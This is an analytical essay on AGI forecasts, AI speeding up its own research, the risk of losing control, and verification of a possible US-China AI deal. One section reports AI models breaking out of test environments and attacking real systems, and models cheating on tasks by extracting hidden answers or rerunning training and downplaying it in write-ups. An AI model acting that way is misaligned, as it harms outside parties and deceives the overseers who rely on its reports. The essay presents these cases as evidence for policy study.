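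| Forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website: AGI | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Models based on the brain's computing power | About 2050 (2020) | About 2030 (2025) |

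The forecasts' shared direction is better evidence than any of the dates, but forecasters read each other's work and can all make the same mistake. The wording of a question also greatly affects the forecasts. The first two rows come from the same surveys, yet their later medians are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

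An older criticism of AGI forecasts is that they put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are made. This criticism rests on a small set of predictions, and the Metaculus estimate doesn't fit it, because it fell from 50 years away to seven.

By late 2026 some people close to the technology expected AGI sooner still. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The name suggests a lower bar than matching the best experts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

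In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed a runaway in which AI makes AI research so efficient that perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo had earlier put even odds on AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, and now thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

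Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel titled part of a 2025 interview with Erdil and a colleague "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, seems to have changed his estimate too. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either probability is high enough for governments to need a plan.

Most of these people work for or advise AI companies, and Kokotajlo is best known for an early forecast, so none of them is a typical expert. The large survey of researchers is more representative, but it is three years old.

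Some of the evidence in RAND's review is out of date. In a 2025 survey it cites, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

The review's estimate that AI could complete tasks of nearly five hours dates from December 2025, when people usually assumed that task length doubled every seven months. METR's chart has since shown it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, five hours would have grown to about 40 by now, a full working week, compared with 16 at the older rate. This is an extrapolation, and direct measurement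 is becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a program. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

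Much of the remaining disagreement about timing therefore concerns whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar problems well or merely score higher on familiar tests. METR's judgement tasks offer a cheaper check. If a model in 2027 designs a test that METR's staff want to use, people who expect AGI in the 2040s should probably expect it sooner.

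### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most strategies, especially deterrence and adaptive planning, need time to work, and a fast takeoff would leave little time. Keeping the lead is the exception, because a lead of a few months matters far more if AI makes years of progress in those months.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

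METR took no payment for the work, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

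Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. Capability grows because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. If better methods used to supply a share s of the growth, and they alone account for the doubling, they must now be improving

(1 + s) / s

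times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done, so the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a four- to ninefold increase in researchers' effective speed. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

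Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which seems to match, but staff reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were 19% slower. Tools have improved since then, though people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting point. With the 1.4 figure and s at a half, it gives a speed-up of about three before allowing for harder discoveries.

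The finding matters for Anthropic's commitments because its policy treats two years of progress in one year as dramatic acceleration. Before going public, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

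Results on whole research projects are less impressive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. The model seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real gain.

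Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still could not fully match it, so both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. However, the test covers only one problem, and Owen and Bye think recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier. The test also doesn't contradict METR, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

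Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up the company's progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

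The public Epoch Capabilities Index can't yet settle whether AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. That gain is about four months of progress at the old rate, but one release doesn't establish a new rate. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration may show up in their own data first.

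Even if METR is right that the rate of progress at Anthropic has doubled, that falls well short of an intelligence explosion. Cotra points out that discoveries get harder, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. Erdil doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of compute, could keep speeding up AI research through many rounds of improvement. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate, probably a lot, once AI does all the research. Cotra says that if acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The next year should therefore be informative. It would support Kokotajlo if progress rose to three or four times the old rate without extra compute, and Erdil if it stayed near twice the old rate. Outsiders will only find out if METR or a similar organization can repeat the measurements, preferably at several companies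 and with fewer redactions.

### Growth in capability and spread through the economy

Progress in the laboratory can be fast while the economy changes slowly. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found minimal economic effects from AI through early 2024.

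Spending on AI has grown much faster since then. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much more or less than the value they gain.

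Some people who expect a fast takeoff accept that today's models are poor substitutes for workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the claim that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. On this view, AI will automate AI research before most other jobs.

The difference matters for strategy because the dangers depend on how capable AI is, while most of the benefits depend on how widely it is used. If Jeffrey Ding is right that power goes to countries that spread a technology widely, a lead in developing AI is worth less, and the case for racing weakens. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current productivity figures can resolve this disagreement, because slow gains would be expected both from an ordinary technology and from a transformative one in its early years. A better test would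 be whether much more capable systems start to solve the practical problems that now delay AI adoption.

### Planning mainly for short timelines

Some people think planners should concentrate on early AGI even if they consider it unlikely. If AGI is 20 years away, there will be time to correct mistakes, and the people who correct them will know more and have better tools. If it is two years away, nobody else will do the work. Planners also know more about the world in which AGI arrives that soon, since the president, the leading companies and relations with China will mostly be the same as today.

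Let p be the chance that AGI comes soon. Suppose a given amount of work lowers the risk by a if it is aimed at early AGI and AGI does come soon, and by b if it is aimed at late AGI and AGI comes late. To keep things simple, work aimed at the wrong date achieves nothing. Aiming at early AGI is better if

a / b > (1 − p) / p.

If the early case has a 20% probability, the top of Erdil's range, work on it has to be four times as effective as work on the later case to be worth choosing. At 50%, it only has to be slightly more effective, so the argument matters little to anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast.

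One reply is that *a* may be small. Work matters more in a short timeline only if it can still succeed, and two years is not enough time to build a new agency or negotiate most treaties. An AI company can write safety tests in that time, so the argument applies much better to its safety staff than to a foreign ministry.

People can't always leave the later case to their successors. Inspectors may not have reliable monitoring equipment in 2035 unless someone starts developing it now. Work on the early case also has diminishing returns. The first team to prepare for AGI arriving in 2027 may do a great deal of good, but the twentieth will do less and could achieve more elsewhere.

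The most serious objection is that acting on a short timeline can do harm if the timeline is wrong. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, which it may need later. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Participants at the 2017 Prague workshop worried that repeated false warnings would leave developers unprepared for a real one. The potential harm is small for writing a safety test and large for an emergency halt. The case for acting on a short timeline is therefore a good reason to start with quick work that needs few resources, but a much weaker reason to rely entirely on an early date.

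### How dangerous AI is to its builder

Supporters of a halt and supporters of keeping the lead disagree most about how hard advanced AI will be to control. This matters because winning is worthless if the winner loses control of its AI, while a halt sacrifices a great deal if control turns out to be easy. The case for Plan A depends on the danger being serious but solvable in about a decade.

In several incidents in 2026, models did things that their developers did not want. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged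 the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July first had to break out of their test environment. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how these agents coordinated and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, often spelling out their reasoning. People could reconstruct what happened from those messages, but they would know much less about a system that reasoned in a form nobody could read.

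Models also cheat at ordinary work. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, though both had recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

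There is strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably make models behave as intended, and that models sometimes mislead the people who rely on them. The evidence that AI would try to take power is much weaker. In most cases of misbehavior, the models were pursuing the task they had been given, but by means nobody had approved. A far more capable system that did the same could still do enormous damage. But customers notice recklessness and cheating, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them.

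Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. People can correct today's models when they misbehave, but may be unable to correct a superintelligence. They also discussed whether misalignment will itself slow an intelligence explosion. Owen and Bye's result gives some support to the idea that it will, because researchers had to check everything the models reported. But a company in a close race might stop checking, and misalignment would then make the explosion more dangerous without slowing it.

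Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 90% if there is a race. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers altogether. The estimates also cover slightly different events, namely a takeover, a catastrophe for civilisation and a disastrous outcome.

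More discussion is unlikely to bring the estimates closer together. In a forecasting tournament that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts and skilled generalist forecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. New evidence might do more, such as whether each generation of models cheats less than the last. A decline that included tests the models could not recognise as tests would greatly strengthen the optimists' case, while a decline only where models detected signs of monitoring would do the same for the pessimists'. Neither result would show conclusively how a system much more capable than its testers would behave.

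### When a deal is better than a race

An illustration with invented values shows how much danger it takes to justify a deal. Let r be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. A good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, so racing is worth 1 − r. A deal halves the risk if everyone keeps it. With probability c it fails because someone cheats, which leaves an outcome worth 0.3. The deal is then worth

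(1 − c) × (1 − r/2) + 0.3c,

and it is better than racing when

r > 1.4c / (1 + c).

If the chance of cheating, c, is 20%, the deal is better than racing once r exceeds about 23%. If c is 40%, r has to exceed 40%. With Christiano's 50% as r, the deal is worthwhile as long as c is below about 56%. With Amodei's range for r, that limit falls to between 8% and 22%. A person who puts r above 70% would do better to take the deal even if it is certain to fail, because a failed deal, valued at 0.3, is then still better than racing.

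The thresholds change considerably with the other assumptions. If a failed deal leaves an outcome worth 0.5, because the honest side notices early and catches up, r has to exceed only 17% when c is 20%. If the deal cuts the risk by a quarter instead of a half, the threshold rises to 35%. A government that accepts Amodei's upper estimate of the danger can therefore reasonably accept or reject the deal, depending on how well it thinks the deal would work and how far it trusts the other side.

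## Disagreements about whether rivals would cheat

Whether a deal is better than a race depends heavily on how likely the deal is to fail. A rival might want to cheat and might be able to hide it. A deal can also collapse if nobody cheats.

### What the two governments have said

In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement committed either government to much. The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and Trump and Xi discussed the subject themselves in 2026.

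At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to China's account, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

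*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts of the agreement. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses the term AI. The difference is trivial in itself, but if the two governments word a one-paragraph agreement differently, they may well disagree about what a long treaty means.

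On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share good practice for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said in an interview that they agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said in the interview that American developers had to keep their lead.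 That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The United States and China have been clearer about what they reject than about what they would accept. Trump has ruled out a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 2 December Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject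 US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

The Chinese refusals are weaker evidence than they look. Amodei asked for China's eventual cooperation in slowing AI down, but in the same essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. A Chinese government that wanted a balanced deal would have rejected that combination too. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, but the article also reports that Beijing has updated its own framework for managing AI risks. Trump opposes a slowdown, so China has not had to respond to an official American offer of one.

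### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for a "first mover advantage". *China's Advanced AI Research*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes this to imply an ever-widening gap between China and less capable countries, because AI could help build better AI. Chinese developers have since come within months of the American frontier. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the Chinese army's requests to suppliers and finds explicit demands for AI tools for surveillance, psychological warfare, and operations in space and cyberspace.

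This evidence doesn't settle whether China is racing to AGI. The 2017 plan predates today's language models, and an army would want surveillance tools whether or not it believed in AGI. On the other side, Beijing's "AI Plus" policy emphasizes spreading AI through industry. Bessent also reports a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 chips while China develops its own, which he thinks are many years behind. The low orders, like Beijing's earlier advice to companies not to buy the H200, are consistent with China expecting a long contest, but they don't show what it is competing for.

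A secret project could make the public evidence misleading. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large military complex near Beijing may hide an AGI data centre. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with such a project would try to conceal it. This is true, but it makes the suspicion nearly impossible to disprove, because a well-hidden data centre would look the same as an ordinary command centre.

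Chinese officials could draw similar conclusions about the United States. In May 2025 members of a US commission on China discussed a government programme to win the AI race, and one put its cost at $10 billion to $30 billion, according to The Washington Times (2025). The evidence supports at most the conclusion that each country wants to avoid falling behind. That is also a motive for cheating, since a government may start a secret project only because it thinks the other has one.

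### Finding hidden chips

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors under the plan could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in large data centres that countries could declare at about 99%.

The project has also estimated how much AI compute China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, assuming that China began a year before the deal and both countries did their jobs well. The 80% interval, as quoted by a reader of the project's list of open questions, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so China could divert the equivalent of 200,000 to 2.8 million.

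Even these small shares amount to many chips. The same reader takes the middle estimate of 1.5 million hidden chips and assumes that one chip has about as much computing power as a human brain. On that assumption, the chips could run more than a million simulated brains if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. The project replied that 1.5 million is the figure before inspectors find any.

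With today's kinds of algorithm, a shortage of chips would slow a covert project considerably. If it has 30 times less compute than a leading company had before the deal, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a sixfold slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute gives

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14,

so an explosion that would have taken one year takes 14. With a slowdown of 3.5 or 8 instead of six, the ends of the estimate's 80% interval, it takes about 6 years or about 22. The difference matters, because six years from 2030 is well before the planned handover to AI in 2040.

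A reader of *AI 2040* asked why cheats would need more than ten years to do one year's work when everyone else was publishing their research. The project answered that cheats can't copy chips, so the estimate depends on regulators holding back better algorithms. Another reader thinks this dependence is less of a problem than it sounds, because about 90% of algorithmic progress requires a lot of compute. The other 10% could still include a kind of AI that needs few chips.

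The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not find one worthwhile. A critic replied that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever happened, because the deal would slow America down. That is a reason to sign, but China would get the same benefit by complying, and the slowdown might end if inspectors caught it cheating. However, low odds of success are less of a deterrent to a government that cheats out of fear.

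All these estimates come from people who recommend the plan, and no inspectors have tried to find a rival's hidden chips under such a deal.

### The state of verification technology

The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where its chips are, how it divides them between training and running models, where its training data came from, and whether it has carried out safety evaluations.

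*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how two countries that distrust each other might check what a data centre is doing. Devices on its internal network record the traffic, and the operator commits to the record so that nobody can alter it later. The inspecting country then picks random samples from the record and reruns the corresponding calculations on isolated computers. This could show, for example, whether the chips were running an approved model or training a new one.

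Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the recorded work breaks the rules and inspectors check n samples, the chance that they miss every violation is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

With 500 samples, inspectors would miss a 1% violation less than 1% of the time, but would miss a 0.1% violation about 61% of the time. This assumes that each check is reliable and that the record is complete. Completeness is harder to guarantee, because inspectors learn nothing from sampling about chips that the network devices don't cover.

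Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Developers must change how a model runs before its calculations can be repeated exactly, and those who have done so report slowdowns from almost nothing to about 5%. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model would be more private but are still far too slow.

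Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, says researchers are now building pilot systems. A pilot between friendly parties would not show that a system can withstand an attack by a hostile government. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research now could make later agreements easier by reducing costs and security worries. Harack also expects severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The Shenzhen agreement, the clearest limit on AI that Trump and Xi have accepted, may be among the hardest to verify because it concerns military decisions.

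### Stolen weights

The 14-year estimate assumes that a covert project mostly has to do its own research. If it stole the weights of an expert-level model, it could skip much of that work and use its hidden chips to run the model. The Soviet Union did something similar with its first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, which copied an American design that spies had supplied.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that full protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. Harris and Harris investigated security at American data centres and AI developers in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They describe an attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.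 The attack would be sabotage rather than theft, so it is only indirect evidence of how secure weights are.

Insiders are a danger too. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files could be useful to a competitor even if they didn't include model weights.

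Plan A would limit how fast data can leave a data centre, so that copying a model over the network would take decades. If the weights take up 10 terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobits a second, copying them would take about 25 years. But the same connection could send only about 2,000 words of text a second, far too little for a large commercial service. The limit would therefore suit a closed research site much better than one that serves the public.

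The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether governments could tell early on that they had made theft of the weights impossible. In its scenario, they are confident enough to resume training in January 2030. The project says training could resume later without harming the plan, but the two governments must eventually agree that the weights are safe.

### Three arms-control agreements

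The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

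This is the best evidence that a great power might sign an AI treaty and cheat on a huge scale. It also shows that an accident can raise suspicions without settling them. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence about an agreement that has them. A large data centre is also harder to hide than a biological laboratory, though a small team looking for better algorithms may be easier to hide.

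New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. Inspections had worked for years, and the agreement broke down openly over a separate dispute. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI agreement in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because each side kept enough warheads to deter the other after the treaty ended, whereas an AI deal could collapse just before one country gained a decisive advantage.

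Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left anyway in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. China may therefore worry that a new American president would leave Plan A, as much as the United States worries that China would cheat. However, the Iran deal limited only Iran's nuclear programme. If the United States left Plan A, China would be free to race too, so a future president would have more reason to stay.

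Kokotajlo offers a more hopeful comparison in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. During the Second World War, American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. So cooperation can survive some cheating. But the two countries were already fighting a common enemy, and their alliance broke down soon after they won.

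Open collapse may be a bigger danger than successful cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose China is certain to cheat and has a 10% chance of success, and treat the two dangers as independent. The chance that the deal survives both is

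0.9 × 0.52 ≈ 47%.

Perfect inspections would raise this to 52%, while halving the chance of collapse would raise it to 68%. The calculation understates the value of inspections, because they also help prevent a collapse caused by suspicion. Even so, the result supports Friedman's complaint that making AI visible to inspectors doesn't make a deal politically possible. Algorism, a more sympathetic critic, also considers human conduct the weakest part of the plan.

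### Past mistakes about rivals

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much on its uranium research, and by 1942 its army had given up hope of a bomb in time for the war. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but hardly anyone followed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

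The "missile gap" that Khrushchev's boasts encouraged was a similar mistake. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but it had four in 1961. Satellite photographs helped correct the estimate, but the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built rapidly too and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by the early 1970s.

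Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. American officials also failed for years to grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Planners therefore can't correct their fears with a simple rule, such as dividing every estimate by ten. This history suggests that they should spend heavily on finding out what a rival is doing before they spend even more on matching it.

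### How preparing for the worst can start a race

Two honest countries can drive each other to cheat. Suppose they have agreed to pause, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has a secret project. An ambiguous sign, such as a large unexplained purchase of electricity, is 80% likely if there is a secret project and 40% likely if there isn't. A country that sees this sign raises its estimate to

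(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 33%.

If each country starts its own secret project as insurance whenever its estimate passes 30%, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. That project then produces signs of its own. The other country's suspicions are now correct, and it starts a project too, so both can later point to real evidence that the other cheated.

Better inspections can prevent this even if they catch no more cheating. If they cut the chance of a false sign from 40% to 5%, the chance that either honest country starts a secret project falls to about 10%. But any sign will then raise the other side's estimate of the chance of cheating to 80%, so the countries need a quick way to explain false alarms. The new incident channel could do this if it had clear rules.

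Something like this seems to have happened inside the Soviet biological programme. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States had a similar programme. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

Planners can reduce this danger by choosing precautions that look defensive to a rival. Protecting model weights and developing inspection equipment would help if the rival cheated, and these steps give it little reason to cheat. A secret training project may offer better protection against a rival that cheats, but it could also lead the rival to cheat.

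### Simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, and decide what to research, how much to invest in safety and whether to cooperate. Facilitators work out the consequences. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

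Races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was crucial because a team could lose its advantage to theft. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. Good outcomes generally required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

These results show how an agreement might form and fail, but not how often either would happen. They come largely from facilitators' observations, and the designers' beliefs about AI shaped the rules. Players also know that nobody will suffer if they gamble and lose. The games are now partly of historical interest because they all took place before the current models and the 2026 talks.

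Beliefs about winning made players more aggressive in RAND's wargames, but a player's position in the race may matter as much. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they were behind. If governments behave the same way, inspectors should pay particular attention to the country that is behind when a deal starts. Letting that country catch up legally, as Plan A does, would remove part of its motive for cheating.

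### Evidence that would change minds

Someone who expects China to cheat should become less confident if Beijing lets foreign inspectors test their equipment in one of its large data centres, or uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure. More talks should do little to change that person's view, since a government that planned to cheat would hold them too. Someone who thinks China is not racing should reconsider if analysts find a very large undeclared data centre, or if Beijing starts buying every H200 it can and gives its best chips to a single project. The same tests apply to the United States, where a secret government project would alarm Beijing just as much.

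Governments could settle part of the dispute about hidden chips by experiment. The United States could have one team set aside a known number of chips and ask a separate team of auditors to account for them. If the auditors repeatedly found 99%, critics should take the AI Futures Project's estimates more seriously. If they found only 95%, the same rate worldwide would leave about 10 million chips missing in the project's 2029 scenario, several times the upper end of its estimate for Chinese diversion.

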